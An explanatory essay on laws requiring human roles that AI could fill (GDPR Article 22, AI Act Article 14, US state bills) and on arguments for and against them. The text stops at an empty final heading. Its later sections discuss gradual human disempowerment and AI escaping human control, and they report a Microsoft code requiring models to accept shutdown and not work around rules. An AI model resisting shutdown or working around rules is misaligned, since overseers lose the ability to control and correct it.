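# The costs of requiring human roles that AI could fill, and the case against such requirements

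## What a human-role mandate is and why people propose one

A human-role mandate is a legal rule that a person must perform, attend, approve or answer for a task that an AI system could do. One example is the rule that an airliner must carry a pilot and a copilot. Another is a rule that a physician must look at an insurance claim before the insurer refuses it. The alternative is delegation, which means letting an AI system carry out a task or make a decision without a person's approval.

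Legislators wrote many of the older mandates when only a person could do the work, so requiring a person changed nothing about who did it. The same wording matters once software can do the job. Newer mandates name AI directly. Khan (2026) tracked state bills on technology and work in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* and found that American states have produced a great many of these newer mandates since 2025.

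### Five kinds of mandate

Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sorted these rules by what they reserve for a person:

- Who may act. An occupational license closes a task to anyone whom the government has not approved, and software cannot hold one. A federal district court upheld North Carolina's restriction on drone operators, whose maps and models counted as surveying, a licensed occupation in the state.
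- Who must be present. Rhode Island requires grocery stores to run at least one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts. The American rule that a freight train carries a crew of two is of the same kind.
- Who decides. A system may recommend, but only a person may issue the decision that takes legal effect. In the year to August 2026 seven states passed laws requiring a person's involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or reimbursement.
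- Who controls the machine. A person must sit at the controls even if they do almost nothing in ordinary operation, as airline pilots often do.
- Who bears responsibility. Corporate officers must certify regulatory filings, and a broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities) must supervise its trading algorithms.

Rinehart considers licensing the strongest exclusion, because a machine cannot qualify for a license, and estimates that about a fifth of jobs require formal certification. In practice, the kinds of mandate overlap. A doctor who signs off on an AI-written diagnosis holds the license, makes the decision and is accountable for it, so repealing any one of these requirements would still leave the doctor in place.

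### GDPR Article 22

The best-known mandate about who decides is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions for it to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing a social benefit counts, as does automatically refusing an online credit application. The idea predates the GDPR. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behavior solely on automated processing, and an EU directive of 1995 extended the principle to other decisions about individuals.

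The article's scope depends on the word "solely." In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", so the article still covers a decision if an employee simply approves every score. The EU's Court of Justice widened the scope further in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it draws strongly on it. Full automation is lawful where a contract needs it, where EU or national law authorizes it, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

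Breaches can be expensive. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and a related duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers whom it flagged for fraud or whose ratings fell too low. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that no human reviewed the deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed the fine.

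The European Commission has tried to loosen Article 22 through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law from November 2025. The package would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that national governments removed the change from an early compromise draft. They agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the original wording still stands. Britain already loosened its rules in February 2026 and now permits significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data such as health records.

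### AI Act Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is one of the rules about who controls the machine. It requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies.

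These duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier extended the deadlines, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Other high-risk systems have until 2028.

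### A ban, a duty and a right

A ban on an AI use, a duty to have a person in the process, and a right to ask for a person afterwards are different requirements, though people often confuse them. In health insurance, Khan reports that a 2025 Texas law bans the use of algorithms in denying benefits. Washington passed a law in 2026 that will impose a duty instead. A physician will have to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a benefit, but the software can still make the first assessment. If patients had only a right to ask for a person, an insurer could let the software deny claims and provide a person for patients who object.

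A ban on an AI use doesn't always reserve a role for people. The EU law that postponed Article 14 also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, a ban that AKOS says starts on December 2, 2026. Its purpose isn't to have people make the images instead. The Texas ban is a human-role mandate, because someone still has to decide which claims to refuse.

The staff time these mandates require varies by orders of magnitude. Suppose an insurer's software handles 10,000 claims a month and would deny 1,000 of them, and a proper review takes fifteen minutes. Reviewing every claim takes 2,500 hours of staff time. Reviewing every denial, as in Washington, takes 250. If patients instead have a right to human review on request, and one denied patient in twenty uses it, the reviews take 12.5 hours. That figure is low partly because the right does nothing for people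 who never ask, and some never learn that a machine decided their case. Rijo notes that most Europeans who do find out learn it by filing a formal request for their data.

Lawyers argue about Article 22 because it contains both a duty and a right. The data protection authorities read it as a prohibition, under which a company must involve a person unless an exception applies. Others read it as a right that individuals have to invoke.

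A duty to involve a human can require very little. Khan found bills that call for "oversight," "meaningful review," "affirmative review" or mere "involvement," and some that exempt a company from disclosing its use of AI once any human has reviewed the document, however briefly. A more demanding 2025 bill in Congress would give health workers the right to override an AI system's recommendation whenever their professional judgment favors doing so.

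Most of these arrangements are usually called "human in the loop", meaning that a person can approve, change or reject a system's output before it takes effect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the person is the outside source, and a query is "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries, so the person can only stop it or let it finish. In an endpoint action, it makes exactly one real query and returns the person's answer as its output. In an involved interaction, it makes several, with no limit fixed in advance.

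Chiodo and colleagues use a route planner to illustrate the differences. A driver who can only accept or ignore a single route is doing trivial monitoring. A driver who chooses between the fastest route and the most fuel-efficient one is performing the endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the planner repeatedly asks the driver about times, luggage and passengers, and may suggest taking the train instead. A stop button by itself counts as trivial monitoring on this scale, and they argue that Articles 14 and 22 only partly account for these differences.

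### Two motives

One motive for mandates is to prevent errors in individual cases. A system may misread a scan or mistake a driver's odd trips for fraud, and a person who reviews the case may notice the error. Under Article 14, oversight should aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Verdier's complaint against Uber reflected the same concern. The person's role here is to serve as a safeguard, and researchers can measure whether it works.

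The other motive is to preserve human influence over society as a whole. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labor and thought. Workers can strike effectively only while someone needs their work. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. People could lose their influence by delegating to AI in many small steps, even if none of those steps is a mistake.

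Unions also back mandates to protect jobs, as Khan notes. Job protection matters a great deal to the workers, but it gives patients and borrowers no reason of their own to want the rule.

### What a cost can refute

Whether a mandate reduces errors depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose that at an insurer, a person working alone gets 8 cases in 100 wrong and an AI system working alone gets 4 wrong. A person who reviews the system's answers corrects one of its four mistakes but overturns two right answers, which makes 5 errors. That is fewer than under the old all-human process, so a defender of the mandate can truthfully report an improvement. But if the insurer would otherwise have used the system alone, the mandate has added one error per hundred cases, plus the reviewer's wages. The system alone is not always the right comparison, because some firms would keep a reviewer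 without any law, and for them the mandate neither costs nor achieves much. And if customers would refuse an unreviewed system, the realistic alternative is the old process with its 8 errors.

There are also two kinds of error. An insurer makes a false approval when it pays for a useless treatment and a false rejection when it refuses to pay for a necessary one. The Texas and Washington laws guard only against false rejections, since they leave the software free to approve claims. Regulators can make the same two errors when they decide whether to allow an AI system. Victims of a dangerous system can often identify what hurt them, but people whom a delayed system would have saved rarely know that it could have helped. Patients whose claims are denied at least learn of the decision by letter.

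Suppose measurements show that the reviewer adds more errors than they prevent, as in the invented figures above, and no better review process is available. The error motive then fails, because review was supposed to reduce errors. The influence motive can survive, because its supporters need only claim that people who hold such roles keep a say in how their institutions run, not that a person decides each case better. One more error per hundred cases doesn't refute that claim, although enough additional errors could still outweigh it. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, the error motive also weakens because a reviewer has less to catch, while the influence motive strengthens because the pressure to do without people grows, and with it the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

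The influence motive has other weaknesses. A token review, in which a clerk approves every score, gives people no influence over decisions and catches no errors. A staffed grocery checkout doesn't seem to preserve any influence over society. Someone could also share the worry about people losing influence and still think that votes, taxes or share ownership would protect them better than reserved jobs.

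A mandate can change gross domestic product (GDP) and welfare by very different amounts, so how large its harm looks depends on which one is measured. GDP is the market value of the goods and services an economy produces in a given period. Welfare is how well people's lives go, including their health, their free time and perhaps their say in decisions. If a self-driving car avoids a fatal crash, welfare rises because someone survives, while GDP gains whatever the survivor goes on to produce and loses the spending on repairs. A reviewer's salary in a public agency counts toward GDP whether or not the reviews help anyone, because statisticians value most government services at what they cost to provide. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme case in which GDP grows quickly, but almost all economic activity goes into running AI systems and people can no longer direct resources to their own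 ends.

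## The case against: let machines decide where they do better

In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most on keeping a person in the process where the stakes are highest, in fields such as medicine and transport. Lobel thinks the evidence for automation is strong in those same fields. Hundreds of bills, reports and executive orders would restrict AI, but virtually none would require it where it has proved safer.

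She argues, there and in the longer *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), that lawmakers should compare a machine with the people who do the job now. In her view, the machine does better on some high-stakes tasks, and leaving it unused in those cases does harm, even if nobody notices. She concludes that a law requiring a person needs as much justification as a law requiring a machine.

### Compared with whom?

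Lobel thinks the main error in AI policy is a double standard. Critics point to an AI system's failures without asking how often people fail at the same work. Human drivers crash too, so we learn little from a self-driving car's crash until someone compares the crash rates.

Machines should also be compared with the people who are actually available. Lobel complains about headlines saying that a radiology program did slightly worse than two highly trained radiologists reading the same scans, or only as well, though most patients never get two such radiologists.

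Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, applies the same test to government and treats human judgment as an algorithm with known faults. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai write that public administrators should ask which kind of algorithm works better, not whether the digital kind is perfect. Groups of people can also make bad decisions. The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022) cites the Bay of Pigs and the Challenger explosion, along with one researcher's estimate that about half of all organizational decisions fail.

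Lobel wants lawmakers to compare people and machines on six axes:

- performance on the desired outcome, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- scalability and access
- opacity, or how well anyone can explain a decision
- how easily anyone can trace and detect failures
- prospects for learning and improvement
- how liability works

A program that reads scans no better than a doctor could still improve access if it runs in towns that have no radiologist. Human decisions aren't necessarily more transparent than a program's, either, since Lobel considers it an illusion that they are easy to understand.

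She attributes the double standard to well-known biases. People prefer the status quo, feel losses more than gains, distrust what seems artificial and overrate their own performance. These biases may explain why mandates are popular, but they don't show that any particular mandate is a mistake.

There can also be good reasons to hold a machine to a stricter standard. A prejudiced caseworker harms the people whose files they handle, while a fault in a program that every office uses harms everyone in the same position at once. Any comparison of human and machine decisions should count such correlated errors, but they don't justify skipping the comparison.

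### Better machines and unseen losses

For the second step, Lobel cites programs that diagnose some cancers and retinal diseases more accurately than doctors. Her favorite precedent comes from aviation, where regulators decided that pilots should give up the controls when a small error is most dangerous. Under Reduced Vertical Separation Minimums, airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of height between them if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying.

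The precedent supports a narrower conclusion than Lobel draws. The rule requires automation of one task, holding altitude, on an aircraft that must still carry two pilots. It shows that the law can require a task to be automated, but not that the pilots can be removed from the cockpit.

Her list of other fields suited to mandatory automation is uneven in a similar way. It includes clearing old criminal records and making government documents searchable, clerical jobs that few people would insist on reserving for a person. It also includes child welfare, where she relies on Amit Haim's study of tools that assisted caseworkers. That study supports having a person work with a machine, and provides little evidence about the machine alone.

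The third step is about harm that nobody records. Lobel notes that reporters readily question the accuracy of a screening program but rarely ask why a regulator hasn't approved it as the safest option. She quotes the philosopher Alex London, who calls doctors' neglect of accurate algorithms a "potentially lethal hubris."

The loss is occasionally visible. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, describes how Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective program for predicting where defective water pipes lay. The city did so in 2018, after residents pressed for people to choose instead, and the people's choices had a far lower hit rate. Flint could see the difference because someone eventually digs up the pipe. There is usually no such check when an insurer or a hospital never adopts a program.

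### A right to demand, a duty to deploy

Lobel's "automation rights" are a right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, where it outperforms people. A patient could insist that software read a scan, much as Article 22 lets a borrower in Europe insist on a person. But Lobel also cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide. If patients outside the experiments do the same, many would never use the right, which may be why she also wants a duty.

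She sees several ways to create one. A regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration could require a system once it proves safer for patients. Negligence law could impose the same requirement without a new statute, because courts already ask whether a defendant kept up with state-of-the-art safety. A hospital that ignored a more accurate program could then be liable for a tumor its doctors missed. For public agencies, Lobel and Coglianese argue that the constitutional duty of good government includes automating where doing so serves public goals better.

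Lobel acknowledges that the regulatory route has a legal problem. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs specific authorization from Congress before it decides a "major question." A rule that automated a whole industry could easily count as a major question.

Lobel's most radical proposal is "a prohibition on humans entering the loop" where their entry would bring error and bias. In a hospital, that could mean barring a doctor from changing the program's diagnosis. Such a ban would require much stronger evidence than permitting automation does. A regulator would have to show that doctors' changes do more harm than good overall, and that nobody can identify in advance the cases where they help. If doctors were reliably right about one rare disease, the better rule would let them override the program for that disease. The proposal is also in tension with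 Lobel's complaint that AI policymakers think too much in terms of "adopt or ban."

Lobel calls AI's risks of inaccuracy, manipulation, concentrated power and job loss "real and significant," but objects to considering them without also considering the risks of not using AI.

### Is anyone owed a human decision?

Huq reaches a similar conclusion after examining four possible grounds for a right like Article 22. He finds that none supports a general right. He considers only decisions by the state, mainly high-volume ones with plenty of past data, such as welfare claims and bail.

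The first consideration is accuracy. American courts ask whether a process keeps errors acceptably low across all cases, and they don't promise each person a correct decision. Huq thinks machines will often do better than humans on that test.

Another argument for human decision-makers is that people may want to take part in their own cases and give reasons. Huq replies that being judged by a person can be humiliating. An overworked official may rank someone in minutes, air their failings and dislike them, whereas software feels no contempt. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Coglianese supports this with the example of eBay, which offers customers a fully automated way to settle disputes. Customers who have used it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute.

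The third ground is that the state owes people reasoned, individual treatment. Huq points out that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when police stop someone on the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. This seems to me his weakest reply, since the lack of reasons in those cases may itself be a fault.

Huq is more sympathetic to the last ground, the effect on society at large. Machine learning favors organizations that already hold data and power. Requiring a person can also slow the state down, which might be desirable for lethal drones. But he thinks an individual right is a poor remedy, because scattered and vulnerable people would have to use it together to shift any power. He would rather break up the concentrations of power directly.

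Huq tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. He leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would add.

One of Huq's own examples shows a possible drawback of this swap. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost out on federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. On Huq's view, Taylor was owed a better machine. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but until such a machine exists, people in Taylor's position still need a person they can contact about errors.

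Huq still thinks machines are unsuitable where there is too little data to predict from, or where a decision has an ethical component. He was writing about the prediction tools of 2020. Scarce data is less of a limit now, because language models can work through a case without records of many similar past outcomes, but the ethical limit is harder to remove with better software.

Not all recent scholars have moved toward Lobel's view. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity, but wants new legal mechanisms that foster human agency and go beyond keeping a person in the loop.

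### Should the state ever require automation?

Another group of critics starts from permissionless innovation, the view that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone shows that they do serious harm. A leading example is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Thierer calls keeping humans in the loop a wise principle and objects only to imposing it from above in every case. He prefers voluntary standards and audits, backed by courts, consumer protection law and product recalls, though he accepts that some advance restrictions may eventually become more necessary.

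His colleagues made the case to state legislatures. In February, Melvin (2026) told Virginia lawmakers in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 1124* that requiring a human operator in every driverless vehicle was like refusing to license any driver, however competent. In May, Greenhut (2026) opposed a similar Alaska bill in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to AK House Bill 217*.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, imagined a world in which everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. Rinehart asks what good that would do when a human lawyer still has to file the motion in court.

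Like Lobel, these writers dislike rules that require human roles, but a legal duty to automate is the kind of top-down rule that Thierer opposes. Some free-market groups object to much milder measures. In 2026 the White House proposed grants and tax incentives to help small businesses adopt AI. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* criticized this proposal, arguing that Congress should neither stifle AI nor encourage its adoption.

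The free-market position is strongest where customers can choose. If one insurer's software settles claims faster and more fairly, people can switch to that insurer, and nobody has to force the others to follow. The case for a duty to automate is better for welfare agencies, because claimants can't apply to a rival agency. Expected progress in AI is another reason to be cautious about such a duty, since a rule that names the best current system could keep out better ones later. Lobel herself criticizes people who treat AI as fixed.

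Coglianese takes a position between the two camps. He and Lai want officials to decide case by case, checking that the task suits machine learning and that the system would demonstrably improve on the status quo. Coglianese (2021) argued that most existing principles of administrative law can accommodate widespread automation, but warned that an automated state could be less empathic. He predicts that people may one day call for a right to machine decisions. Lobel goes further, arguing that the law should already be preparing such a right.

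### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument compares a machine with a person, but most new mandates require a person as well as a machine. A program that beats doctors by a wide margin could still do better, or worse, with a doctor checking it. To show that the law shouldn't require a person, critics need evidence about how the two perform together.

The claim of equal justification is more convincing. A duty to involve a person and a duty to automate both take a choice away from hospitals, firms and patients, and either can kill people if it is wrong, so neither should be accepted just because it is familiar. But this argument supports Thierer's conclusion at least as well as Lobel's, since one natural response is to impose neither duty.

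The argument also depends on what "better" means. In an invented example, caseworkers at a benefits agency decide 10,000 claims a month, wrongly refusing 300 and wrongly approving 500. Software would wrongly refuse 450 and wrongly approve 50. The software would make 500 errors instead of 800, so on accuracy alone a duty to deploy it would apply. But it would also refuse 150 more people who qualify, while making 450 fewer improper payments. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than three times as bad as a wrongful payment should prefer the caseworkers.

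Measuring fairness as well doesn't always settle the matter. Huq notes that the common measures of false positives in bail algorithms can't all be equal across groups at once, so someone has to decide which one matters. He adds, rightly, that going back to human judges doesn't avoid the problem.

Lobel's six axes are meant to prevent judgments based on a single number, but they have no weights, so they don't settle whether to prefer a system that is ahead on speed and access but behind on traceability. Lobel's list in *The Case for Automation Rights*, a short post from earlier in 2024, also included the protection of rights and liberties, among them equality and privacy, as a separate factor, which the later essay leaves out. Neither list includes people's influence over their institutions, so a machine could do better on every factor and the comparison would still not address that motive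 for mandates.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to letting machines decide where they do better. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so replacing human judgment isn't an improvement just because that judgment is flawed. Their argument is stronger for sentencing someone than for reading a scan, where the patient mostly wants the right answer.

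### Jobs and safety as separate questions

Lobel advises lawmakers to treat a system's safety and the jobs it destroys as separate questions. Supporters of a California bill to keep human operators in self-driving trucks promoted it both as a safety measure and as protection for the state's 60,000 truckers, but the governor vetoed it. Lobel would rather deal with job losses through retraining, taxation and social welfare.

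This is plainly right as a rule for handling evidence. A truck's crash rate doesn't depend on how many drivers it replaces. Mixing the questions also lets supporters present job protection as safety. The Washington Examiner's *Embracing the future* (2026) accuses backers of similar truck bills of doing this.

It works less well as a rule for making decisions, because a legislature votes on one bill with both effects. If lawmakers approve the trucks this year on safety grounds and leave the drivers for later, the drivers bear the risk that the retraining money never comes. They have also lost their best bargaining position, because before the vote they could trade their consent for compensation.

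Kulveit and colleagues' worry about disempowerment raises a further difficulty for Lobel's separation, which assumes that some other policy can make up for whatever the jobs provided. On their account, job loss changes who holds power as well as who gets paid, and a welfare check doesn't restore the ability to strike. Another policy can probably replace the lost income, but it is much less clear that one can replace the lost influence.

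### The facts the critics need

The case against mandates depends on several empirical claims, and the more ambitious proposals need more of them:

- The machine does better than the people who would otherwise do the work, on real cases and on the outcomes that matter, and continues to do so as conditions change.
- Adding a person makes the results worse, or improves them too little to justify the expense.
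- Mandates really do prevent or delay use.
- The resulting losses in lives, health or output are large enough to outweigh what the mandate protects.
- Regulators can tell which system is better, and can withdraw a requirement when that changes.
- Other policies can make up for the income and influence that people lose with their roles.

Lobel's duty to deploy depends on the fifth claim, but repealing a mandate doesn't, because hospitals and firms would make the choice themselves. Her prohibition on human involvement depends on both the fifth claim and the stronger form of the second, that people make the results worse.

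## The case for: keep people in the role even at a cost

Defenders of mandates can accept most of what Lobel says about accuracy. Their main concern is what happens to a society that no longer needs people to run it. That concern would apply even if every machine worked well.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from history that states serve their people partly because they need them. A state that needed educated workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed a motivated army drawn from the whole population had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people in the security services, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Delegating these roles to AI could gradually end a government's dependence on its citizens' cooperation.

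### The rentier-state comparison

Rentier states, which live mainly on outside income such as oil revenue, already depend less on their citizens than other governments do. Kulveit and colleagues note that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that a government with money to hand out can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in a similar position.

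The comparison with oil states could overstate the danger or understate it. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a state doesn't necessarily abandon its citizens once it depends on them less. But Norway still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to do most of its work. Oil money can pay soldiers but can't replace them, whereas AI might eventually replace soldiers, tax officials and workers together, which no oil state has experienced.

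### Why no single step looks harmful

A ministry with twenty departments might automate one each year, and each step would save money and reduce errors. At the start, a strike or mass refusal by the staff would stop the ministry's work. By the fifteenth year it would cause only some delays, and by the twentieth there would be no staff left to refuse. Yet an auditor who examined any single year's change would probably approve it.

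Competition pushes in the same direction. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. The final result can come about without anyone wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues add that the drift can happen while each AI system does exactly what its owner asked, so testing systems one by one for safety wouldn't reveal it.

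According to this argument, the welfare payments Lobel proposes as part of a remedy for lost jobs could make matters worse, because they would give the state economic leverage over the people who live on them.

### What the authors concede

Kulveit and colleagues list several ways to limit AI's influence, including laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on what AI may do in particular fields, and taxes on AI revenue that would help pay for human participation. They openly acknowledge that these measures have drawbacks.

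They write that such measures "will often involve sacrificing potential value." That sacrifice also gives companies a reason to evade the requirements. The more a company gives up by keeping people in charge, the more it gains by delegating to AI despite the law. Mandates would therefore come under the most pressure where AI is most useful.

The measures also work poorly if only a few countries adopt them. Those countries could fall behind, leaving the strongest economies where people have the least influence. The paper concludes that such limits will serve "mostly as stopgaps" on the way to something more robust, and says nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

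A stopgap can still be useful if people use the extra time to find a better remedy. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated institutions that hand more and more decisions to AI. Without safeguards, the loss of people's capacity to govern became irreversible in 15 to 20 years. With formal ways to contest decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact problems, it took 25 to 35. Those dates depend on the feedback loops Sahoo built into the model, so they are poor forecasts, but the difference between them illustrates the decade or so that defenders hope to gain.

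### Someone to answer and someone to listen

Other arguments for mandates don't depend on predictions about society. One is that somebody must be answerable for a decision. A court can question an official, and an employer can dismiss one. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI decisions may be too complex for people to review without relying on more AI.

A dispute in Houston shows what people lose when nobody can explain a decision. In 2011 the city's school district refused to renew more than 200 teachers' contracts, citing low scores from a proprietary program that estimated each teacher's effect on test results. The teachers could not see how the program calculated their scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let their due process claim go ahead, and the case later settled.

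The case supports answerability, but it counts against the view that a human role is enough to secure it. The district's officials ended the contracts, and the teachers still got no explanation. To be answerable in a useful sense, a person needs to be able to explain a decision and reverse it. Someone who signs every output but can't change any of them only gives the public a person to blame. A law need not require an answerable person for each decision. It could require a named executive to answer for the whole system, which would take far less staff time than reviewing every decision.

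Another argument is that people are owed a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court set out a test for how much process someone is due. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, how far extra procedure would reduce errors, and what it would cost the government. An accurate and cheap program could do very well on this test, because the test gives no weight to being heard.

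Defenders of human roles think it matters that people are heard. A mother who is about to lose her benefits may want someone to understand her situation, even if the answer is still no. Research on procedural justice finds that how people are treated affects whether they regard an outcome as legitimate. Huq replies that an overworked official can humiliate people. This is a fair warning about how hearings go in practice, but people can still want a good hearing.

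An agency could still let software decide claims, but employ people to hear claimants and give those employees the power to add facts and send a case back for reconsideration. That would meet much of the demand for empathy while keeping most of the software's accuracy. But it wouldn't satisfy anyone who believes that a person should take moral responsibility for refusing them.

### Skills that fade

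People also need skill to notice when a system has failed and to take over from it. Some clinical evidence suggests that they lose this skill when they work with AI. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks. When they worked without it afterwards, their rate of finding adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, was 21% lower than before. The drop is worrying, but the group was small, and a change in the mix of patients could account for part of it.

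They also cite an experiment in which students who had unrestricted access to the language model GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on an unassisted exam than students who had gone without it. A version that gave hints but not answers produced no such decline. This suggests that people can use AI without losing skill if they keep doing the hard part themselves.

Park and colleagues built a mathematical model of the process. Human skill, H, runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people delegate:

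$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H + \varepsilon)(1 - H)(1 - D) - \beta H D$$

The first term is learning, which shrinks as delegation (D) rises because it requires practice. Learning also requires some existing skill, and the small constant ε allows for retraining people who have almost none. The second term is forgetting, which speeds up with delegation. A separate equation makes D grow whenever the AI is more capable than the person. As people forget, they therefore delegate more, which makes them forget faster.

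In a simulation of 100 people using an AI with a capability of 0.9, where 1 roughly means expert level, skill fell to 0.159. When a rule made people do 20% of their tasks without AI, skill settled at 0.305, or 92% higher. That is still less than a third of full skill, though the paper describes it as preserving most human capability. Even a rule covering 40% of tasks left skill at 0.528.

These results come from a model. For each of four fields, including colonoscopy, the authors chose a forgetting rate that reproduced a single observed decline, so the model's match with those declines doesn't test the theory. They acknowledge this. The model's most dramatic prediction is that skill collapses suddenly once AI capability passes about 0.85, and they call this a hypothesis. Their policy simulation also assumes an AI slightly worse than an expert. People would be tempted to delegate more to a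 stronger system, so the same amount of practice would probably preserve less skill.

Practicing without AI would also sacrifice more output if AI made people more productive. Park and colleagues estimate that people produce about 20% less on days without AI, which implies that AI raises their output by only about a quarter. If AI quadrupled their output, one day without it would lose 75% of that day's output, or 15% of the output of a five-day week.

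The skill argument supports requiring people to do some of the work themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, already recommends that pilots fly manually more often in quiet phases of flight. A hospital could likewise have doctors read some scans unaided. In the model, a doctor who merely approves a program's answers has delegated the work and gets no practice from it. Real reviewers may retain some skill, particularly if they form their own opinion before seeing the program's, but a rule that they approve its answers doesn't require that.

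### What Britain and Microsoft mean by control

In late 2026 a government and a large AI developer both endorsed human control in principle. On November 30 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a committee of MPs that people must always keep control of AI systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would rest on four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve the public good.

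Burnham's immediate concern was AI that builds more capable AI. In the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister reads from a letter by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute stressed its uncertainty but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them."

This is an attempt at the international coordination that Kulveit and colleagues say is necessary, but the guardrails don't reserve any job or decision for a person. A benefits agency with no caseworkers could comply, as long as officials could monitor its software and stop it. Britain had loosened its own rules on automated decisions nine months earlier, and those looser rules are compatible with the guardrails.

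Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on September 14. The company's guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It ranks human control above both capability and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

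Like the defenders of mandates, Microsoft accepts some lost output, in its case from failed tasks. But the code governs how a model behaves, not who does the work, and Microsoft can rewrite it. A model that followed it perfectly could still replace every clerk in the imaginary ministry. Burnham and Microsoft mainly worry about AI escaping human control, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen even with obedient AI, because people keep choosing to hand over the work.

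### Influence or its appearance

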